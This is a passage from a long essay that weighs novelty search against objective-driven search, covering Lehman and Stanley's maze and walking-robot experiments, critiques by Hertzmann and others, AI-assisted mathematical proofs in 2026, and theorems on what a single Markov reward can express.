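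The experiment is good evidence that selecting pictures for their resemblance to the Skull is a poor way to produce it. It doesn't show that a search without a target would find the Skull again. Woolley and Stanley took their targets from pictures that had already been found, and they concede that Picbreeder found the Skull only once. Even people who try to breed it again from scratch find the task virtually impossible. Woolley and Stanley answer that Picbreeder shouldn't be judged by any single picture, because it kept producing recognisable pictures of one kind or another, just as natural evolution keeps producing new species without repeating old ones. This is a reasonable defence of Picbreeder, but it is little help to someone who needs a particular picture.

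The formula that replaced the visitors could not detect features a person could notice, such as a blob's symmetry or faint resemblance to a face. Some of the difference between the two searches may therefore come from human taste rather than the lack of a target.

### How novelty search works

To test the idea without relying on human taste, Lehman and Stanley needed something a program could measure. Stanley says he would have liked to reward interestingness, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula. Novelty is a rough substitute, since interesting things are almost always new, although many new things are dull. Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They started with NEAT, an existing evolutionary algorithm that begins with small neural networks and gradually adds to them. They changed only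 the score it used to select parents.

The designer first chooses a behaviour characterisation, the features of behaviour that the program uses to measure novelty. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only each robot's final position. Two robots that finish in the same corner therefore count as identical, even if they took different routes.

The program then compares each new behaviour with the current population and with an archive, a permanent record of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The novelty score is the mean distance to the *k* nearest behaviours:

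*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

Here *x* is the new behaviour, *μ*₁ is its nearest neighbour, *μ*₂ is the next nearest, and so on. The designer also chooses the distance measure, dist. A behaviour enters the archive if its score is above an entry threshold. In the 2008 experiments, *k* was 15 and the threshold started at 3.0. The program lowered the threshold by 5 per cent if it tested 2,500 robots without adding any to the archive, and raised it by 20 per cent if it added more than four in that time. Every robot also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering the archive regardless of its score.

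Suppose robots move along a line, the archive holds the end points 0, 1, 2 and 9, and *k* is 2. A robot that ends at 3 is 1 and 2 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. A robot that ends at 6 is 3 and 4 away from its two nearest, so it scores 3.5. Novelty search therefore ranks the robot at 6 higher. If the goal is at 4, ranking by closeness to the goal puts the robot at 3 first.

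With an entry threshold of 3, only the robot at 6 joins the archive, and the scores then change. Counting only the archive, a second robot that ended at 6 would score 1.5, because it would be 0 away from the first and 3 away from the robot at 9. A robot that ended at the goal, at 4, would now score higher, with 2, although the novelty score doesn't take the goal into account. A separate check detects when a robot reaches the goal, so that the search can stop.

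Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not be endless, because the number of meaningfully different behaviours is often manageable when countless different networks send a robot to the same place. The archive also steers the search away from behaviours it has already found. And because NEAT begins with small networks, it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

### The maze experiments

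Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring robots in two simulated mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that detected the direction of the goal. It had 400 time steps and succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. The first method scored novelty, the second scored how close the robot finished to the goal, and the third assigned scores at random. Each method had 40 runs in each maze, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

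| Score | Medium maze solved | Mean evaluations | Hard maze solved | Mean evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

Scoring by closeness to the goal worked in the medium maze, but it was about three times slower than scoring by novelty. In the hard maze, it did no better than random scoring. NEAT used the same settings throughout, so the difference must come from the score.

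The 2011 article repeats the 2008 figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. But Lehman and Stanley report in the 2011 article that Jean-Baptiste Mouret had since reproduced the maze results with a different evolutionary algorithm.

They also varied the behaviour characterisation. Recording a robot's position 200 times instead of once at the end made no significant difference. When they divided the maze into a grid of sixteen squares and recorded only the final square, the search took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as before. Using the robot's distance from the goal as its behaviour worked much less well, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the program treated useful discoveries as repeats. Novelty search therefore doesn't need an objective, but someone still has to decide which differences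 in behaviour count as new.

Closeness to the goal is also a weak baseline in a maze. A 2015 review on a University of York website compares using it to walking towards a distant exit sign, and calls this a greedy algorithm because every move must be an immediate improvement. A comment under GreaterWrong's review of the book suggests A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, which can use an estimate of the remaining distance without getting trapped in a dead end. Rutt made a similar objection, citing Trémaux's algorithm, which solves mazes by marking the paths already taken. Stanley replied that the maze is only a metaphor for problems whose layout nobody knows, and that people do try to solve hard problems by watching one crude number.

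The reply fits the experiment, in which the program was searching for a network that could steer a robot rather than for a route on a map. But it also means that the results count only against greedy use of an objective. A person or program that can plan, remember and turn back may use the same objective without getting stuck.

### Taking away the outer wall

An outer wall kept the robots inside the hard maze. Lehman and Stanley removed two walls to open the maze, then ran each method 100 times. Novelty search solved the open maze in only 5 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when the maze was enclosed. Searching by closeness to the goal solved the open maze in 2 runs, which is not a significant difference from novelty search's 5.

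They attribute this to the open space, where the robots could reach new places without learning anything. In a closed maze, a robot soon has to get better at avoiding walls to reach somewhere new, but outside it can drive off at a slightly different angle.

The line example shows the same effect. With 6 in the archive and a wall at 10, no robot can score more than 2.5. Without the wall, a robot that ends at 20 scores 12.5 and one that ends at 30 scores 22.5, so the search keeps favouring robots that go further into empty space.

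This shows that novelty search had relied on the walls to keep the robots among behaviours that might be useful. It is not an argument for returning to the objective, which did no better in the open maze. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search may also be unsuitable for sorting patterns into categories, because that task lacks the natural limits of a physical one. In the book they argue that the real world has its own constraints, and that anyone who wants to keep doing new things must learn how the world works. That will be true of some pursuits, but in others people can go on producing trivial variations, much as the robots did outside the maze.

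Lehman and Stanley had designed the two original mazes with dead ends that would mislead a search guided by closeness to the goal. For *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they therefore generated 360 mazes at random and evolved small programs to steer the robots. They ran each of the three methods ten times in every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two. All three methods did worse as the shortest path grew longer, though novelty search coped better, and none could reliably solve many of the mazes whose shortest path was longer than 80 steps.

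Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative support for a bolder claim, that beyond a certain difficulty it may be futile to aim at any specific result from a random start. In the book they cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no search algorithm is best across all possible problems. Neither the mazes nor the theorem establishes this claim. Every random maze had a path to the goal that a route-finding algorithm could have found. And as Rutt observed, the theorem doesn't prevent people from using what they know about a particular kind of problem to choose a suitable method.

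### The walking robot

The two-legged robots had a harder task than the maze robots because they had to balance. Their only sensors registered whether each foot was touching the ground. In 50 runs, NEAT rewarded robots for the distance they travelled in 15 simulated seconds. In another 50, it rewarded them for novel behaviour, measured by the position of their centre of mass at one-second intervals.

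The best walkers from the novelty runs travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the distance runs. The best gait from any novelty run covered 13.7 metres, while the best from any distance run covered 6.8 metres. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced the repeated, rhythmic steps that walking requires, but more than 40 per cent of the distance runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps.

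These results make it less likely that novelty search merely suits mazes. However, the novelty runs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04. The behaviour characterisation may also have contained a hidden objective that favoured walking over falling. It used squared distances from the starting point, so a robot that walked a long way counted as very different from all the robots that had fallen early.

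Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They argue instead that a search can use information other than progress towards a goal. They add that novelty search applies no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one, and suggest using an objective to refine its most promising results.

### From mazes to schools and science

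In the book, Stanley and Lehman conclude from the AI results that modern society has become obsessed with objectives. The mathematician Reuben Hersh makes the same leap in his review, *Novelty Wins, "Straight Toward Objective" Loses!* (2015), which summarises the experiments as showing that rewarding novelty is the best way to make progress towards an important, difficult goal.

Education is one of their main cases. Stanley compares a school system that pursues higher test scores to a robot that tries to get closer to the exit. Scores may rise for a while and then stall, because the reforms that would eventually help most may not raise them at first. Stanley would replace standardised testing with peer review among teachers. Each teacher would present their methods to a few colleagues, probably fewer than a dozen. Reviewers would intervene if a class was failing badly, and otherwise pass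 on promising ideas for other teachers to test and build on, as visitors did on Picbreeder.

Stanley and Lehman object to funding science by consensus. Reviewers who have to agree may settle on a safe proposal that continues existing work. They therefore suggest reserving some, but not all, funding for proposals that sharply divide the experts. In AI research, papers usually have to beat a benchmark. Stanley and Lehman imagine a journal whose reviewers may discuss an idea but not its results.

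The maze experiments show that rewarding progress towards a goal is not always the best way to reach it, so anyone who defends a target only by assuming that it is needs a further argument. The experiments also reveal a warning sign, which is a measure that improves for a time and then stops well short of the goal.

They can't show how often institutions are in that position. Lehman and Stanley sampled 360 mazes, but nobody has a comparable sample of school systems run with and without targets. Unlike the simulated search, education officials can also read about reforms elsewhere, plan several steps ahead or change a measure that has stopped working.

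Failure also does much more harm in a school. Novelty search tested about 35,000 robots in an average successful run of the hard maze, and a robot that hit a wall harmed nobody. A government can try only a few national reforms in a decade, and children have to live with the bad ones. The program could also recognise success at once by checking a robot's position, but people disagree about what a good education is, so they might not recognise a successful teaching method.

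Stanley's peer-review plan avoids some of these difficulties. Thousands of teachers already try different methods at the same time, their judgement replaces a novelty score, and the check for failing classes limits the harm. The plan resembles Picbreeder more than the maze, so Picbreeder is better evidence for it. But Picbreeder's visitors could judge a picture at a glance, while the effects of a teaching method may take years to appear.

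The book cites Finland as evidence from real schools, because it gives teachers more autonomy and does not impose standardised tests on pupils. One country's example can't separate the effect of that policy from everything else about its schools. The book supports the example with a study of Finland's success in PISA, an international school test, so its evidence against using tests to direct teaching still relies on a test to judge the results.

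Some of the book's other examples concern a different problem, Goodhart's law. Stanley and Lehman tell of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead snakes, and of people who responded by breeding cobras. Closer inspection might have stopped the breeding, but it would not prevent deception in a search, where a robot can get closer to the goal and still end up in a dead end without anyone exploiting the measure.

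The systems that Stanley and Lehman admire contain many people with goals. Technology as a whole has no final objective, but individual inventors often do. Stanley and Lehman acknowledge this when they credit innovation partly to the diversity of people's goals. For institutions, the better-supported advice is not to impose one goal on everybody, which is much less drastic than abandoning goals.

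### Survivorship and the cost of undirected search

The book also draws on the histories of successful people and companies. Johnny Depp wanted to be a musician before becoming an actor. Nintendo sold playing cards, ran a taxi service and made instant rice before it turned to electronic toys and video games. These examples can be criticized for survivorship bias, because they leave out people and companies that changed course and failed. Stanley and Lehman also cite a study in which nearly two-thirds of adults attributed their career choice partly to chance. That figure doesn't show whether those people did better than others who followed a plan.

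The best answer to this charge comes from the robot experiments, in which Lehman and Stanley counted failed runs as well as successful ones. But this answer covers only the tasks they tested. Finding out whether people who follow their curiosity succeed more often than people who stick to a plan would require a similar count of failures and successes in both groups.

Rutt, a former entrepreneur, asked when novelty search makes sense for people with limited resources. Stanley replied that it depends on risk. Following what is interesting can bring large rewards but guarantees nothing, so people who can't risk ending up with nothing may be wise not to try it. Rutt suggested that it suits cases in which experiments take few resources and people can run many at once. This fits the evidence from the simulations and Picbreeder, where both conditions held.

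The other drawback, which Matuschak points out in notes on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, is that anyone who takes the book's advice must give up any sense of control over the outcome. Stanley agrees that someone who wants to get into graduate school shouldn't just do interesting things and hope, because they might achieve something else worthwhile but not get a place. The approach therefore suits a research funder that would welcome any of a hundred discoveries more than it suits a patient who needs a treatment for one disease.

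## The case that a well-chosen objective is enough

Defenders of objectives can agree that a robot gets stuck if it turns towards the exit at every step, and reply that it is using a good goal badly. They hold that people and machines reach ambitious results by pursuing goals, as long as they state the goal at the right level and can explore, remember and plan on the way. Some go further and claim that a single number can express any goal. That position answers the evaluation claim and should be tested separately, because a number might describe a goal perfectly and still be a poor guide to reaching it.

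### Innovators with broad goals

Stanley and Lehman tell how Elvis Presley's signature sound came from playing around in the studio, and conclude that having no objective can lead to great discoveries. In *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist who also paints, argues that Presley and the band did have an objective, to record a good song. He says they made unplanned discoveries because they pursued that broad goal through an open-ended process.

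Hertzmann finds the same pattern in the film of the Beatles at work in January 1969, when they had a few weeks to write and record an album. Paul McCartney improvised on a guitar until he had a melody and a chorus. The group then tried different versions of what became "Get Back", and at one point considered making it a protest song about anti-immigration policies. If they had, listeners would have assumed that the song began with the message, when it actually began with the music. Hertzmann's own painting of the Radcliffe Camera in Oxford began as a realistic watercolour. Halfway through, Hertzmann became frustrated and added ink lines, and was happy with the result even though it wasn't the realistic picture originally planned.

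Part of this disagreement is about what "objective" means. Stanley and Lehman object to judging each step by its closeness to a fixed result, and nobody could have measured how close McCartney's first chords were to a good song. But a broad goal still affects the search, because the band uses it to decide what to keep and when to stop. By the same reasoning, Picbreeder's visitors had the objective of breeding a picture they liked.

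Hertzmann's reply is weakened by the fact that a goal this broad fits almost any success. "Record a good song" helps explain why the band kept going until they had one, but not why they ended up with that particular sound. Hertzmann also quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who claimed never to have started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Hertzmann can count that as an objective, while Stanley and Lehman can count it as the lack of one. Stories about artists can't show which reading is right without a comparison group of people who played around with no wish to make anything good.

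### Novelty search and a route planner

Hertzmann also doubts that open-ended search is a real alternative to optimisation. Hertzmann argues that novelty search applied to path planning is essentially a variant of the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a route planner that Steven LaValle introduced in 1998.

An RRT starts from one position on a map. Until its tree reaches the goal, it repeatedly picks a random point, finds the nearest position in the tree, and adds a new position a short step closer to the point, unless an obstacle is in the way. Suppose a corridor is 10 metres long and the tree has positions at 0, 1 and 2 metres. The position at 2 metres is the nearest to any random point beyond 1.5 metres, so the planner extends the tree from there 85 per cent of the time. The tree therefore grows mostly into unexplored space, much as novelty search favours robots that finish far from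 earlier ones.

This resemblance supports Stanley and Lehman's argument as well as Hertzmann's. The basic planner chooses its points without regard to the goal, though many versions occasionally pick the goal itself, and engineers use it because heading straight for a goal often fails. The two methods also differ in what they require. An RRT needs a map and a way of moving on from any position in the tree. Novelty search alters neural networks, and a small change to a network can send the robot somewhere quite different.

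The comparison does undermine the idea that people must give up an objective to avoid its traps. An engineer running an RRT has a destination throughout and leaves the exploring to the planner.

### One reward for every goal

Computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a more general defence. It is the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. The hypothesis concerns how to express goals, not whether an agent will achieve them.

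In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel seeking food has to recognise nuts, climb for them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead its rivals. A designer who rewarded an artificial squirrel for staying fed would therefore not need a separate reward for memory or planning, because the squirrel needs both to stay fed.

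"Reward Is Enough" does not guarantee that an agent will learn quickly by maximizing reward, and Stanley and Lehman's objection applies here. A clumsy squirrel still finds the occasional nut and can improve from there, but a beginner rewarded only for collecting a diamond in Minecraft earns nothing on almost every attempt. The paper's argument is therefore most convincing where poor performance earns some reward and better performance earns more.

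Defenders of reward can also argue that novelty search supports their view, because it breeds from the robots with the highest novelty scores and so maximises a number too. On this reading, Lehman and Stanley showed that closeness to the exit was the wrong number for the hard maze. This describes the algorithm fairly, but it makes the hypothesis less informative. If any rule for preferring one behaviour to another counts as a reward, a designer can no longer use "reward is enough" to decide whether to reward progress, novelty or something else.

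### Move 37

Go is the standard example of a simple objective leading to a creative result. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people now consider the move reasonable.

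However, AlphaGo learned from human games as well as from its own wins and losses. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players. They then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo did better when the original suggested the moves to examine. The researchers write that this is presumably because humans pick a more diverse set of promising moves. Move 37 therefore came from a system that combined a fixed objective with varied ideas from human play.

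AlphaGo Zero, its successor, is a cleaner test because it learned only by playing against itself, without any human games. Silver says that over 40 days of training it discovered the joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that people had developed over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. Silver attributes this to millions of "micro discoveries", each of which the program kept because it worked against its current play.

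This is strong evidence that a fixed objective can produce new and surprising stepping stones. But self-play has three advantages over the maze. One of the two players always wins, so even a very weak player gets a useful signal. The opponent improves with the learner, which keeps the next step within reach. And winning is the goal itself, whereas distance to the exit is only a proxy for progress and can mislead.

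### Conjectures chosen in advance

Mathematics is a harder test than Go because people have spent much longer failing to solve its famous problems. It also has a precise check for success, since a computer can confirm every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

According to GreaterWrong's review of the book, Stanley and Lehman hold that objectives are deceptive for "just about any problem that's interesting". But in 2026, AI systems solved several interesting problems that people had picked beforehand. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

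The most important case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and the error in that estimate depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. The hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would keep the error as small as possible.

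Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a member of staff told an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic calls this improvement an unintended by-product.

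On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked the code and certified the proof of the hypothesis. They have "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

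Choosing a problem in advance matters because a list of solved problems can be misleading. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so most attempts led to no published result. Anyone who looks only at the successes could conclude that AI solves whatever people aim it at. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on why this proof is different. Before it, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the great test.

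The proofs refute the strong claim that aiming at a distant, ambitious result is futile. They are weaker evidence about the maze argument, because nobody guided the work by measuring how close it was to a proof. Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and then looking for a similar situation in the real problem. Someone who does this has a goal but is willing to work on something else for a while.

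### How much earlier mathematicians supplied

Stanley and Lehman's supporters can reply that the AI systems took only the last few steps. Generations of mathematicians had already laid the stepping stones, often while working on other problems, and the systems had learned from their writings. Even the Riemann hypothesis would then count as a modest objective, and Stanley and Lehman exempt modest objectives from their argument.

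There is good evidence for the first half of this reply. Experts had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but it needed none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. The November proof draws on even more existing mathematics. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on a very early reading, it appears to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, sees most of the last 50 years of number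 theory in it.

Other results of 2026 have a similar history. OpenAI's model also proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down under a smooth external force. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier step from 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder to look for a breakdown in the related Euler equations.

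The second half of the reply, that these people had other aims, is weaker. Alpöge says the Riemann proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That result is far closer to the final goal than vacuum tubes were to the computer. Alpöge writes that the "shadows" of the hypothesis have guided mathematicians for 150 years. Hou and Luo were looking for the kind of breakdown that others later proved. In these cases a distant objective seems to have helped people decide which stepping stones to lay, as Hertzmann would expect.

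Failed attempts can also produce something useful. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Gowers took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and went on to find that if you keep doing this with *n*th powers, you eventually get the same number, *n*!, repeated forever. The goal was hopeless, but pursuing it led to this discovery, and Claude's better bound on the zeros came about in much the same way. Both results fit Stanley and Lehman's account, since they are stepping stones found while aiming at something else, but in each case the aim was an ambitious objective.

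The timing in November also fits a view between the two sides, in which each search has a goal and the variety comes from having many goals at once. Alpöge's chronology begins with a result about the "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the general proof on 16 November. OpenAI's work on a long list of targets helped someone at another company reach a different target six weeks later.

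Stanley and Lehman's exemption for nearby objectives is hard to apply if people can't tell which objectives are nearby. Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they expected one in the 2040s. If the hypothesis was nearly within reach in 2026, neither forecasters nor most experts knew it. Most experts would not have tried to prove it if they had followed a rule that permits only nearby objectives.

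### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Both sides can explain a proof once it exists, so it would help to have their predictions beforehand. Researchers could give copies of one model the same computing budget and the same fixed list of open problems. They would tell some copies to solve a particular problem and others to explore whatever seemed interesting in the same field. Independent mathematicians would count the listed problems each group solved and judge any other discoveries, without knowing which group had made them. Stanley and Lehman's view predicts that the explorers would do better on the most distant problems, while Hertzmann's predicts that a clear but flexible goal would help.

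A harder experiment would remove some of the stepping stones. Researchers could train a model only on mathematics written before Stepanov's argument, then ask it to prove a result that depends on that argument. If the model reinvented the missing tool because the proof required it, that would support the case for objectives. If only a model without a target found the tool, that would support the claim about search. AlphaGo Zero already passed a version of this test when it rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, but it could play unlimited games against itself, with a definite result each time.

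Once mathematicians have identified the main results used in the November proof, historians could also record what each result's discoverer was trying to do. This record would support Hertzmann if most of the results came from work on the hypothesis and its counterparts, and Stanley and Lehman if they came from unrelated work. The discoverers' published introductions may not be reliable evidence of their motives, though, since mathematicians often mention a famous problem to make their work look important.

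Any such study must also separate the machine's contribution from human guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reports that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge chose the toy setting, and Claude then suggested steps that Alpöge found astonishing. Human taste may have contributed to this success, as it may have in Picbreeder.

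### When a proof is only a proxy

Even if the case for objectives is entirely right about search, it would still be an open question whether a proof is the right thing to measure. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for their real goal of furthering human understanding. The proxy worked well because people usually had to understand a theorem before they could prove it. When a machine can produce and check a proof without anyone understanding it, having the proof no longer suggests that someone understands the theorem.

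In a declaration that Tao published in September (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, argue that AI companies harm mathematics when they solve its problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) argues separately that a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem would have little direct practical value, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Much of the problem's value lies in the methods people develop while trying to solve it, and Tao warns that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

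In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37. The comparison fits the surprise of the proof better than it fits what happened afterwards. Go players could study the move on the board and adopt it. But experts who read Alpöge's outline of the proof told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of it, and the computer-verified version is far too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians may still extract the ideas, as they did with the quasi-Riemann proof.

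Defenders of reward answer that "produce a valid proof" was the wrong reward and that someone should write a better one. This assumes a suitable reward always exists, and whether one does is a mathematical question.

### Two rooms and two actions

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a reward can express. They assume that the designer knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable and that the environment is fixed. The designer may use only a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action and not on what came before. A task can be described as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, or a ranking of the resulting histories. For each type of description, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give efficient procedures that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

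A small example shows why. An agent visits room 1 and then room 2, whatever it does. In each room it chooses action *x* or action *y*. The designer accepts either action, as long as the agent chooses the same one in both rooms. An editor applies this kind of rule when accepting either British or American spelling but not a mixture.

The return is the sum of the rewards from the two rooms. Write *r*₁ for the reward in room 1 and *r*₂ for the reward in room 2. If the agent chooses *a* and then *b*, its return is

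*G*(*a*, *b*) = *r*₁(*a*) + *r*₂(*b*)

Adding up the returns of the two accepted behaviours gives *r*₁(*x*) + *r*₂(*x*) + *r*₁(*y*) + *r*₂(*y*). The two rejected behaviours add up to the same four terms in a different order, so

*G*(*x*, *x*) + *G*(*y*, *y*) = *G*(*x*, *y*) + *G*(*y*, *x*)

Suppose both accepted behaviours are optimal, with the highest possible return *M*. The left side is then 2*M*. Neither term on the right can be larger than *M*, so both must equal *M*. The rejected behaviours are therefore optimal too, so no reward that depends only on the current room and action can make exactly the accepted behaviours optimal.

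The problem remains if we relax the requirement and accept every behaviour whose return is above some pass mark. If both accepted behaviours are above the mark, their returns add up to more than twice the mark. The returns of the two rejected behaviours have the same sum, so at least one of them must be above the mark too. Discounting the second room's reward doesn't help either, since it only multiplies *r*₂ by a constant.

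This may not matter to a designer who only wants the agent to behave acceptably. Rewarding *x* in both rooms makes (*x*, *x*) the only optimal behaviour, and an agent that learns it never breaks the rule. But the same reward is a bad success metric, because it gives the acceptable (*y*, *y*) a lower total than either of the mixed behaviours. This small case is therefore a bigger problem for evaluating agents than for training them.

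### What memory adds

The difficulty disappears if the state in room 2 includes the agent's action in room 1. The designer can then give a reward of 1 in room 2 when the two actions match, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the returns from this reward with those from two memoryless rewards.

| Behaviour | 1 for each *x* | 1 for either action | 1 for a match, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *x* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
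| *x*, *y* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *y*, *x* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *y*, *y* | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only the last column separates the accepted behaviours from the others. The reward is still Markov, since it depends on the current state and action, but the state now includes part of the past. The scoring programs that Davidson and colleagues wrote for games that people invented need memory for the same reason.

Adding memory gives the agent more to learn, and how much more depends on how well the designer chooses what to store. Suppose there are ten rooms in a row with the same rule. If the state records every earlier action, the agent can be in any of 1,023 states. But the state only needs to record the first action. The designer can subtract 1 each time a later action differs from it, so that only consistent behaviour gets the best return of 0. There is then one state in the first room and two in each of the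 other nine, for a total of 19. An agent has far less to learn with 19 states than with 1,023, but the designer has to know in advance which part of the past matters.

This weakens the negative result as an argument against single metrics. Abel and colleagues show that a reward can fail for a particular description of the environment, not that it fails for every richer description, and the two-room case is easy to fix. But nobody has written down the rule for "build a scenic waterfall", and no amount of memory can supply it.

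### The conditions a single reward still needs

Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which preferences a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles in which each history has some probability. A Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions, the first four of which come from expected utility theory.

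| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, even if the answer is a tie | Refusing to rank a fast run against a cathedral |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change their order | Liking two buildings equally but preferring a coin toss between them |
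| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for any gain in speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step affects the value of every later history in the same way | Accepting only the same action in both rooms |

The fifth condition is the one that makes a reward add up step by step. It requires the value *u* of a history to have the form

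*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *t* is a single step, *h* is everything after it, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and *γ*(*t*) is a discount that can't be negative. Putting the same step in front of two continuations can therefore never reverse their order. The two-room rule does reverse it, because the designer prefers *x* in room 2 after *x* in room 1, but prefers *y* after *y*. If the state includes memory, the second choice after *x* and the second choice after *y* count as different situations, so there is no reversal.

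The other four conditions are harder to repair in this way. Independence matters most for open-ended work. Suppose a designer runs a hundred copies of an agent, and each can build a cathedral or a ship. The designer would be equally happy with a single cathedral or a single ship, but doesn't want a hundred cathedrals, and so prefers each copy to toss a coin to decide which to build. No reward for one copy's run can express this preference, because the expected reward from a coin toss is the average of the two equal rewards. The designer can avoid the problem by treating all hundred runs as one long history. Novelty search similarly uses an archive to make a robot's score depend on what earlier robots did.

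When a preference violates continuity, designers often approximate it with a large penalty. A penalty of a million points for each death will rule out most risks, but an agent will still accept a tiny risk of death if it expects to gain enough speed, so a finite penalty does not quite express "never".

A judge who settles on weights has complete preferences between the three invented Minecraft players from earlier, and a single score can represent those preferences exactly. The theorem doesn't imply that judges with different weights should agree. If a judge considers the fast player and the builder impossible to compare, no single score can represent that view, because a score always puts one player ahead or makes them equal.

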